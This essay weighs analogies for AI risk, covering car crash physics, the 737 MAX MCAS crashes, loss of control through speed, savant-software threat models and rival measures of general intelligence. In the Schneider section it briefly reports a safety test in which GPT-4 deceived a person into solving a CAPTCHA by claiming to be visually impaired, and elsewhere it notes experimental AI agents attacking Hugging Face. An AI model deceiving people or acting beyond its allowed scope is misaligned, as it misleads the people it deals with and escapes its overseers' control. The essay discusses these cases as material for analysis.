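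Speed limits help the most because speed appears in both parts of the formula and also increases the energy of a crash. A driving test does not give anyone faster reflexes, but a licence that a court can take away helps keep the drivers who are slowest to react or most drunk off the road. Other safeguards matter only once braking has failed to prevent a crash. A 75 kg driver travelling at 50 km/h has about 7 kJ of kinetic energy. If a seat belt and a crumpling bonnet stop the driver over half a metre, the average force is about 14,500 newtons. If a rigid dashboard stops the driver in five centimetres, the force is ten times as great.

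A car also needs a path, and a river or a row of bollards will usually stop it. It needs a driver too, and the driver may be dangerous. In July 2016 a man drove a 19-tonne lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. He could choose an unprotected street, so the lorry under his control was a strategic risk even though the machine itself could not react to anything. But the lorry's energy and the space in front of it still limited how many people he could kill, however cleverly he drove.

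Traffic does kill about that many people a year. The latest count from the World Health Organization (WHO), in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), is 1.16 million deaths in 2025. The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011, a period in which the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. The number of deaths fell by 9%, according to iRAP's *Road deaths fall by 9% globally but stronger action is needed*. The Global Burden of Disease study's estimate is higher, at 1.34 million deaths in 2023, as Adhiambo (2026) reports in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*.

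According to WHO figures, road crashes kill about 3,200 people a day, nearly all of them one or a few at a time. Because a crash in Lagos does not cause one in Lima, the total varies little from year to year and has no obvious way of suddenly growing a hundredfold. Small, separate accidents also give people many chances to learn. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of the deaths, which is nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries. Part of the gap exists because poorer countries have more motorcyclists and pedestrians on their roads, but it also suggests that the death rate depends heavily on roads, laws and hospitals, since the physics is the same everywhere. Governing cars has not made them harmless, and another technology with the same safety record would still kill many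 people.

Haddon's limit does not apply to software that acts by sending messages. A forged email that persuades a clerk to open a sluice gate contains almost no energy, and the harm comes from the water. To work out the most damage such a program could do, one would have to add up everything its messages could set in motion. That is easy for a program with access to one thermostat, but much harder for one with an email account and a company credit card.

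### Machines that replaced horses

Cars and tractors replaced horses and mules in most of their work, despite having no intelligence of their own. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers bought tractors because they ploughed more land in a day and needed no feed in the winter, and then bred fewer horses. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role as the most important factor in production would shrink as the horse's had.

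The horses complicate the argument that a machine is harmless as long as somebody is driving it. Nearly every one of those tractors had a driver who controlled it well, but this didn't help the horses, because the drivers were pursuing their own purposes, not the horses'. A worker whose employer buys a machine to replace her may be in a similar position, even if the machine is fully under control.

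But two differences weaken Leontief's comparison. Farmers kept horses to pull and carry, and engines could do both, while people have many more skills to sell and can learn others. People can also own machines, vote, and tax the machines' owners, and horses could do none of these. How far these differences protect workers depends on how many human skills machines come to match at a lower price, and on who owns the machines. Neither depends on whether the machines have goals. Horses also had no control over farming to lose, so their decline is better evidence about jobs and incomes than about whether people could lose control of the world.

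### When events move faster than the driver

The stopping distance also provides an argument that speed alone can take control away from people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), in which "x-risk" means existential risk, begins with the observation that perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to react. In the example above, brakes that stopped the car dead would still leave 42 m of travel at 100 km/h. The argument then goes as follows:

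1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster changes leave them with less control.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people are not involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile, or even particularly clever. Simple programs trading on a stock exchange could act faster than the exchange's supervisors can respond. A government's reaction time is the months or years it takes to gather evidence and pass a law, and its braking time is however long the law takes to work.

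Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build automated tools with a tightly limited scope to do the fast parts, while people keep control of the whole system. A car's airbag, for example, inflates within a few hundredths of a second of an impact, far sooner than any driver could act, but it does nothing else and nobody thinks of it as controlling the car. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes could have serious consequences. They point out that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. If they are right, society will have more time to respond than the speed of the software suggests.

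The reply works well when engineers know in advance what the fast part has to do. It is less convincing when the fast part needs judgement, as it might if a company had to respond to an attack on its computers within seconds. Even narrow automation can take control from the person in charge. Lanier's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a flight-correction feature that in some cases worked against the pilots' commands and caused two crashes, which killed 346 people. He blames the way Boeing sold and documented the feature and trained pilots for it, and thinks the feature was probably useful. His diagnosis is fair, but it means that Narayanan and Kapoor's reply holds only if the people in charge know the automation is there and can overrule it.

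Safeguards against speed have also tended to come after accidents. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Learning from the crash was tolerable because the market recovered most of its losses within the hour, but this approach would not work for an accident that nobody could reverse.

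The argument from speed has weaknesses, some of which AI Impacts lists. AI may speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves, and it is unclear how much deliberate steering has helped civilisation survive so far. The same reasoning would also have supported alarm about many earlier technologies. Anyone can measure a car's speed and its driver's reaction time and work out whether the driver can react in time, but nobody has the equivalent figures for society as a whole, so the argument identifies a way of losing control without showing that it is likely.

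### Cars without a human driver

Self-driving cars add cognitive ability to a strong, fast machine, and so far this seems to have made it safer. In a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes involving the company's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles in four American cities, the taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers' employment at Waymo is a reason for some caution, although they took the taxis' crashes from reports that the law requires the company to file.

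There is too little data yet to tell how many lives the taxis save. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 deaths per 56.7 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have about an even chance of driving that far without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

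Human drivers also make their mistakes separately, while a fleet of driverless taxis shares its software. A faulty update, or a successful attack on the company's computers, could affect thousands of cars at once. Shared software would therefore weaken one of the features that keep road deaths spread over many small events. But a correction also reaches every car in the fleet, whereas a driving school can't correct all its former pupils.

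People control a Waymo taxi without steering it. The passenger chooses the destination, the company chooses the streets where it operates, and the state can stop it from operating. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a competitor, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing those permits is a large part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. They also note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much more each version could do than the last. The cars gained independence slowly, at a single task, on public roads where others could see them fail.

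A machine can be far stronger and faster than people, and even steer itself, and still be under their control. But this requires that somebody can direct or stop the machine in time, and the comparison with a car is based on that assumption. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport discusses the attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which came from OpenAI's experiments with AI agents. He likens the experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation challenge. Newport blames the people who released the agents, and his comparison supports this. But people can be to blame for what an AI system does even if nobody could direct or stop it in time, so whether anyone has that control is a factual question to be settled for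 each system.

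## Sensors, calculators and chess programs that beat people at one task

Bulldozers and cars exceed people in physical ability, and pocket calculators exceed them at arithmetic, a cognitive ability, but nobody fears these machines. Cognitive ability alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, since people have more reason to worry about lorries than about calculators.

In a 2014 passage about bats, calculators and chess programs, Bostrom acknowledges that some machines beat people at one task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the passage in full. Bostrom expects software to overtake people at more and more specific tasks, and he thinks specialised systems will have many uses. He thinks the deeper issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence "to substitute for humans across the board".

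Bostrom does not treat superhuman cognition as the hazard. A chess program has cognitive ability in the full sense, since it takes in a position, predicts the replies and chooses a move. It even responds to precautions, because a player who blocks one attack soon faces another. But it can only make chess moves. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that the smartest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not make a legal move. The argument about general reasoning therefore depends on the range of things a system can do, and harmless calculators don't count against it.

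The same paper argues, however, that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and that no sharp break separates narrow from general intelligence. One can list what a particular machine can do without settling whether general intelligence is one measurable thing.

### What a sensor can do by itself

One common kind of smoke detector contains a small lamp and a light sensor, placed so that the lamp's beam misses the sensor. When smoke drifts in, it scatters some of the light onto the sensor. If the current from the sensor passes a fixed level, the circuit sounds a horn. The detector is better than a sleeping person at detecting a fire.

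A photoelectric smoke detector measures only the light that reaches its sensor. It has no model of fires, houses or people, so steam from a shower can set it off as easily as a burning curtain. Its only output is the horn, and it cannot call the neighbours or decide to give the family more warning next time. A thermal camera has a richer output but similar limits. Infrared radiation warms each point on its chip and changes that point's electrical resistance, which the camera converts into brightness on a screen. A firefighter can then see a person through smoke, but the firefighter decides what to do. A more sensitive camera would only produce a sharper picture.

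Such a device can still contribute to a death by failing. A family that relies on a smoke detector with a flat battery may sleep through a fire. Testing the detector once a month removes most of that risk.

The danger increases when somebody connects the sensor to something powerful. Some ships protect their engine rooms with carbon dioxide, which puts out a fire by displacing oxygen and would also suffocate anyone inside. If a smoke detector opened the gas valves directly, a false alarm caused by steam could kill the crew in the room, while the same false alarm at home would only wake the family. Designers therefore add a siren and a delay, or require a person to release the gas.

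In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the artificial intelligence researcher Alan Bundy (2017) recalls that a moonrise and a flock of geese both set off missile early-warning systems, and that a person in the loop was able to stop any retaliation. The Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, would have had to act within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war that the system was supposed to prevent.

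In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, describes such cases in general terms by separating a *central system*, which has some degree of intelligence, from the *peripheral systems* through which it changes the world. Gas valves and missiles are peripheral systems, and so are words, because they can move people to act. A central system with no peripheral systems can't harm anyone, however clever it is.

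### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a small vane on each side of its nose. The flight-correction feature in Lanier's example, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), was a program that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle seemed too steep. AVweb's *Lion Air*, which summarises Indonesia's final accident report, notes that MCAS relied on a single vane.

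When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its two vanes gave readings about 21 degrees apart. Nothing in the cockpit showed the difference, according to the official Indonesian account, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, though the speed was fairly high and the nose nearly level. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

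The captain kept the plane under control by using a switch to move the tail back each time, then handed over to the first officer. The next activation lasted eight seconds and moved the tail setting from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations lowered it more. By the end, he was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, and the plane was still descending. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that it crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

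On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from two 737 MAX crashes to 346. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that a broken vane had falsely indicated a stall to the MCAS software, which repeatedly pointed the nose down, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vane had come off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but thought the Ethiopian report should have given more weight to the crew's handling of the emergency. It also noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the crash.

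Several safeguards failed before the first crash:

| Safeguard | What went wrong on the Lion Air plane |
|---|---|
| Calibration | A repair shop in Florida set the vane wrongly, and the check after installation did not catch the error |
| A second sensor | The right-hand vane worked, but MCAS did not compare the two |
| A cockpit warning | The certified design included an alert for vanes that disagree, but a software error disabled it on planes without an optional display |
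| Fault reports | The previous captain left the shaking column and the tail problem out of the log |
| Training | The crew did not know about MCAS, and the first officer was slow to find the right checklist |

The details about the repair shop come from the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), which adds that American regulators revoked the shop's certificate. The rest of the table draws mainly on KNKT. Boeing knew about the missing alert, but judged that it didn't affect safety and put off the fix until the next software update. KNKT thinks the alert would have led the maintenance engineer to the faulty vane. Without it, he followed the instructions for a different fault and flushed the tubes that measure air pressure.

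These are all ordinary engineering safeguards. To illustrate the benefit of the second sensor, suppose each vane gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, and the two fail independently. A program that uses one vane will act on a false reading once in 100,000 flights. A program that compares both vanes, and switches itself off when they differ, can act on a false reading only if both fail on the same flight, which happens once in 10 billion flights. The drawback is that the program is unavailable on about two flights in 100,000. Boeing's redesign, which American regulators approved in November 2020, compares the vanes in this way and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly in response to one high reading.

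The arithmetic would be wrong if ice or careless maintenance disabled both vanes together, so engineers have to look for shared causes of failure. A bird hits a vane regardless of which one the software uses, but a saboteur could find out which one it uses and would damage both.

MCAS was following a fixed rule, though from the cockpit it might have looked like an opponent because it kept undoing the pilots' corrections. On the flight before the crash, another crew had the same problem with the same plane. The captain cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. When he restored it while working through a checklist, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the crew set the tail by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. MCAS had no other way to move the tail, whereas an agent with general reasoning might have looked for one.

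### Whether narrow systems are enough for a catastrophe

Bundy thinks that machines with narrow skills threaten individuals but not humanity, unless people let one unleash weapons of mass destruction. Sotos sees more danger in what he calls *savant* software, which greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas. Examples are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. He worries most about a malicious person using savant software to design a pandemic microbe. He argues that software capable of this must arrive before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with nearly everything else. By then, people with savant software may already pose so much risk that a superintelligence adds little.

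Sotos supports this with a formula. Suppose *N* people can each end civilization, and each has the same independent chance *P* of doing so in any year. Civilization then survives for *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). Its median lifespan, the point at which that probability falls to one half, is roughly 0.69/(*NP*) when *P* is small. With 3,000 molecular biologists and a *P* of one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same *P* would shorten the median by 28 days.

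The result depends on giving the superintelligence the same odds of ending civilization as a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, and correctly says that this is equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. He does not calculate how that would change the 231 years. The last column of this table shows the change for three values of *N*.

| People who could end civilization | Median lifespan without a superintelligence | Loss if its yearly odds are one in a million | Median lifespan if its yearly odds are 5% |
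|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23,100 years | 745 years | 14 years |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 180,000 | Just under 4 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

The last row uses Sotos's estimate of how many people have sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques, based on how many published at least five relevant papers between 2008 and 2015. With that many people, even a very dangerous superintelligence makes only a modest difference, whereas it makes an enormous one with 3,000 people. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the one-in-a-million odds are an assumption. Even on the last row's figures, civilization had about a 40% chance of surviving the five years since Sotos wrote, so its survival is only weak evidence against those figures.

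The first row raises a problem for Sotos's advice to spend limited resources on reducing the number of people who could cause a pandemic and making them less likely to try. If this left only 30 such people, a superintelligence with 5% odds would account for nearly all the remaining risk. The importance of superintelligence therefore depends on how well people have dealt with the other dangers.

Sotos also argues that if people alone have a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. But if a superintelligence alone also had a 99% chance, people would likewise add at most one percentage point. Whichever danger one counts second looks unimportant, though removing only one would leave the chance of disaster at 99%.

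The central and peripheral systems that Sotos describes are also not independent. Sotos points out that Stalin's brain could not have killed a million people in two years if it had been in Switzerland, because it needed the Soviet security apparatus. But Stalin gained control of that apparatus through years of political manoeuvring, which is itself a use of general reasoning. An agent that can write a persuasive letter might similarly obtain more connections than it was given, which a smoke detector cannot do.

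The malicious biologist's software also depends on a person. It narrows the search for a microbe, while the biologist chooses the aim, obtains the supplies and hides the work. Smallpox, which Sotos also mentions, did harm without any reasoning, as an asteroid would. His argument therefore shows that machines with general reasoning are not the only source of catastrophic risk, and perhaps not the most immediate. It would show that such machines add little risk only if the other risks were already very high and stayed that way.

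His practical advice is still sound. Careful controls on dangerous biological work would help against a terrorist and might also delay a hostile superintelligence, which could not instantly produce billions of doses of a virus. For the same reason, it makes sense to check what a system can control before trying to determine how intelligent it is.

### Savants with a wide range

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant" in a different sense. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she defines a *savant system* as one that exceeds people in some respects and has serious deficits in others, but it need not be narrow. She counts today's chatbots as savants. They can write a long paper in seconds and have scored better than most people on law school admission tests, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. She still regards them as general intelligences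 because they combine many subjects and kinds of input. She groups savants with superintelligence as *hyperintelligent* systems, and warns that people who wait for AI to become humanlike may fail to notice the hyperintelligent systems that already exist.

A calculator and a chatbot can both be savants, but their harmlessness would need different explanations. A calculator is harmless because it can only calculate. A chatbot's deficits protect people only if it can't make up for them. Schneider cites a safety test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to be visually impaired. The test shows that such a workaround was possible, but not that chatbots often use one.

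Schneider also worries about weapons connected to sensor systems and to faulty AI, a concern similar to Bundy's about missile defence. Her larger fear is that many AI services, built by competing companies, will interact in ways no company can control. She offers little evidence that this has happened yet, though the Flash Crash may have been a small example.

### Safety and generality inferred from narrow success

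Chess programs have been safe largely because their abilities are narrow, so their record is weak evidence that cleverer machines will also be safe. Floridi (2016) dismissed Elon Musk's fear of superintelligent machines, pointing out that Deep Blue and the quiz program Watson are both versions of Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which has limits. But that model covers every ordinary computer program, including any dangerous ones, so the two examples are little help in judging which programs are safe.

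Bundy warns that many people make the opposite inference and assume that a machine which beats everybody at Go must be clever in other ways too, as a human champion probably would be. They may then trust a diagnostic program with a disease it was not built to recognise. Bundy proposes that each system contain a model of its own limits and warn its users when a task falls outside them. The original MCAS did neither, and it kept acting when the two vanes were 21 degrees apart.

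Bundy's warning has held up better than his forecast. In 2017 he expected AI to remain a "zoo" of different machines, each intelligent enough for its own task, and he pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo needed a person to move its pieces. If Schneider is right about chatbots, some machines can already do many different tasks. Bundy was right that AlphaGo's success was no evidence of general ability, but its narrowness was not good evidence that later systems would be narrow.

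*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies the same caution to failures. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but this doesn't prove that it lacks ability in general, just as optical illusions don't prove that people do. You have to test a system on many different tasks to judge its range. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays should therefore find out what else the program can do and whether anyone plans to let it order drugs, since another thousand correctly read X-rays wouldn't show either.

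## Whether general reasoning is a single ability, as strength is

The argument about general reasoning assumes that a machine can have more of it than people do. That makes sense if general reasoning is at least roughly a quantity, as strength is. If the phrase only names a collection of unrelated skills, a machine that beat people at many of them would be like a set of calculators, and calling it "better at general reasoning" would mean very little.

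The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends the idea of general intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence to strength. When he says that Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. Even if strength has no hidden essence, the word is useful because people who win at one of these things usually win at the others. It would be useless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength. The word is also too imprecise to settle whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but box worse. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way, so we can say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler but not whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

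Alexander supports the comparison with a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and one of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is 52% for the SAT and 58% for grip.

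The two correlations are less comparable than they look. Squeezing with the left hand and then the right is nearly the same task twice, while algebra and reading are different tasks, so a comparison of arms with legs would be fairer. Richard Bohannon and colleagues made that comparison in 2012 and reported the result in their title, *Grip and Knee Extension Muscle Strength Reflect a Common Construct among Adults*. Both of Alexander's figures also depend on who takes the test. Grip strength in the two hands will correlate more strongly in a group that mixes teenagers with pensioners than among young rowers. Few people who would do badly on both halves of the SAT take it, which probably lowers the correlation between the halves. The small gap between 0.72 and 0.76 therefore means nothing, but the two correlations are still roughly similar.

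If Alexander is right, intelligence and strength have the same standing as concepts. Anyone who dismisses the argument about AI because intelligence is too vague to exist would then have to reject strength as well. Being one real thing also wouldn't make reasoning special, so any difference in kind between the two abilities would have to lie in what they do.

### A score over all environments

Some researchers want a definition precise enough to apply to anything. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job. The agent's score is

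Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with these terms:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer program could describe and that never pays more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit.

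Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits what one has seen. This weighting gives very low scores to specialists in complex tasks. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 20 bits, and the longest was chess (which would in fact need many more). A chess computer that earned the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would score 2^(−20), or about one millionth. A simple learner that earned 0.5 and 0.4 in the two easy environments, and nothing at chess, would score 0.5/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.075. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations.

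Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuited to testing real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the same formula works with a smaller set of environments, but then somebody has to choose the set. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the formula gives the simplest problems a very high weight, and that complexity is a poor stand-in for difficulty. Legg and Hutter concede that complexity and difficulty differ, since an elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

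The weights also depend on the computer that runs the descriptions. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for any reasonable computer, while *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". The second view is easier to defend, because a computer with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in three bits, which would raise the game's weight to one eighth and make Deep Blue appear highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore gives a single scale only after someone has decided what counts as simple.

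### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky measures a process's optimization power by its results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he counts the possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the process's preference ordering as the one it achieved, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. A process that reaches the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. One that gets the second best of eight has 2 bits.

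The table applies both definitions to three of the objects from earlier comparisons.

| Object | Universal intelligence | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | It always "does" the same thing, so it collects only what an environment pays for that. In one that pays for changing one's action, it earns nothing and a coin-flipper earns half | None worth mentioning. Gravity predicts where a rock ends up, and talk of its preferences adds nothing |
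| Car | Without a driver, the same as a rock. A bigger engine doesn't help, because only signals count | Very few arrangements of its atoms would drive, but the credit goes to the designer |
| Chess program | Very low | High, in one domain. If random moves would win one game in a million, a win shows about 20 bits |

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and does not equate it with these bits. A chess program does not meet his definition because it works in only one domain, and it does poorly under Legg and Hutter's formula for much the same reason.

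Bits also measure how rare a solution is rather than how difficult the task is. A reader named Toby illustrated this in a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* with two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify (all ones or all zeros), so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce either string. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but most people would call this the harder problem. Yudkowsky replied that a string of identical digits really would be harder to find by guessing at random, and that the first task looks easy to people because they see the short program at once.

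The count also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, interprets the measure as the chance of doing as well by default, before the agent acts. A commenter on the review observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person's power changes with the surroundings. The review looked for a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, and found none that worked.

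### Hanson's production function

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky had proposed measuring a system's efficiency by dividing its power by the resources it used. Hanson objected that this "makes little sense" and that Yudkowsky should use a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on all the inputs together. It shows how much output would rise if you added memory and changed nothing else. A single ratio doesn't show how the effect varies by input. For example, a system short of memory may gain nothing from a faster processor.

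Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits by operations was naive, and his own example shows that the result can be badly misleading. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both score 40 bits per trillion operations. Random guessing would need about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, tries to reach a 40-bit target. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind does about as well as random guessing. An 80-bit target would take about 1.2 trillion trillion guesses, some 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

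He doubted that production functions would solve the problem, however, because economists add up unlike things by their market prices, and someone needs intelligence to set those prices. He also wanted to recognise intelligence in a system without already knowing what the system values. Hanson admitted that the hard part of his own approach was deciding which inputs or features count as intelligence.

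Yudkowsky fell back on a *partial ordering*, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked. This is a weaker claim than saying that intelligence can be measured on a numerical scale, but it is enough for the argument about AI. That argument requires a machine that clearly outranks people, by any amount.

### The case against one scale

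The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject even a rough ranking of all minds from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call AI "strange" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that people do not. Any overall score needs a list of tasks and a weight for each. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give it a very different score. Leaving out vision or the use of the hands would omit much of what human brains do, but including them requires deciding how much catching a ball should count relative to solving an equation.

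Suppose that system A scores 90 at maths and 40 at vision, and system B scores 60 at both. With equal weights A wins by 65 to 60, but if vision counts double, B wins by 60 to about 57, so their ranking depends on the weights. A third system that scored 95 and 70 would beat them both under any weights. Similarly, whether Tyson or Schwarzenegger is stronger depends on how strength is measured, but both are stronger than the grandmother. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about close cases, but their example of rival formulas does not apply to a system that is ahead on nearly everything. They also say that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent" that the correlations between abilities are weak, so much of the dispute depends on how strong those correlations are, which can be measured.

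In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, which nobody has a scientific way to do. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects the same of AI, because engineers face trade-offs and a device that does everything will not be the best at any one task.

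His physical comparison is accurate, but it is less reassuring than he thinks. Tractors replaced horses even though they can't jump fences. Trade-offs also limit a design only when its budget is fixed. A penknife has a worse blade than a kitchen knife of the same price, but an expensive penknife may cut better than a cheap kitchen knife, and AI developers have kept spending more on each new model.

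In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023), Julian Togelius, who studies AI in games, compares intelligence to several other quantities. It might be like mass, which has one definition for every object and no upper limit. It might be like speed, which needs a direction, so that going north means not going south. It might be like colour, which has several dimensions, each with a maximum. Or it might be like funniness, since people agree that some jokes are better than others, but it is hard to imagine one ten times funnier than the best one ever told. Togelius says he is confused. His main conclusion is that people who argue about AI often treat intelligence as if it were mass, without good reason.

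The comparison with speed can be tested. If being good at one thing were like heading in one direction, being good at another would often mean turning around, and some abilities would correlate negatively. In people, abilities mostly correlate positively. Togelius himself notes that the leading psychological theory has about ten abilities, all correlated with a general factor called *g*.

### Whether correlation is enough

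One reply to these critics is that the differences among people were never the point. The entry *General intelligence*, written from the side that worries about AI, compares people with chimpanzees. The species that lands probes on Mars is also the one that proves theorems, forges anchors and captains ships, though evolution prepared it for none of these. The entry infers that such tasks must share a good deal of mental work under the surface. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between smithing and sword-fighting, but both need fine control of movement and plans made of smaller plans. (The entry is less reliable on *g*. It says that a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' French and English marks accounts for 67% of the variation, when the right figure is 45%.)

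The question then becomes how similar the tasks are. A program that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, and anyone who wanted to prevent that would have to add a restriction. At the other extreme, playing noughts and crosses requires no general ability. The entry admits that Go turned out to be closer to noughts and crosses than some people had predicted. So if a developer promises a machine that can design medicines but not poisons, the promise depends on whether those tasks are as similar as driving blue cars and driving red ones.

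*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* shares the worry about general AI but argues that abilities correlated in humans need not be correlated in machines. The post imagines three abilities (social, spatial and scientific) and sets a system's power equal to their product. If systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided system is the most powerful, so a builder with a fixed budget would choose it. The numbers are invented, but they show how an AI might be dangerous while remaining poor at most things.

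Readers of the post also argued about a "sports quotient". One said that a person of 150 pounds would beat a person of 500 pounds at almost any sport, so general athletic ability must exist. Another answered that Olympic athletes have very different bodies because each event rewards a different build. Both can be right, since a general factor may explain most of the difference between fit and unfit people but very little of the difference between a champion weightlifter and a champion marathon runner.

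### Evidence from AI systems

AI systems allow a more direct check, since researchers can give the same tests to hundreds of them. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Using factor analysis, a method for identifying a few underlying variables behind many correlated scores, they found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but the gains shrank as size increased.

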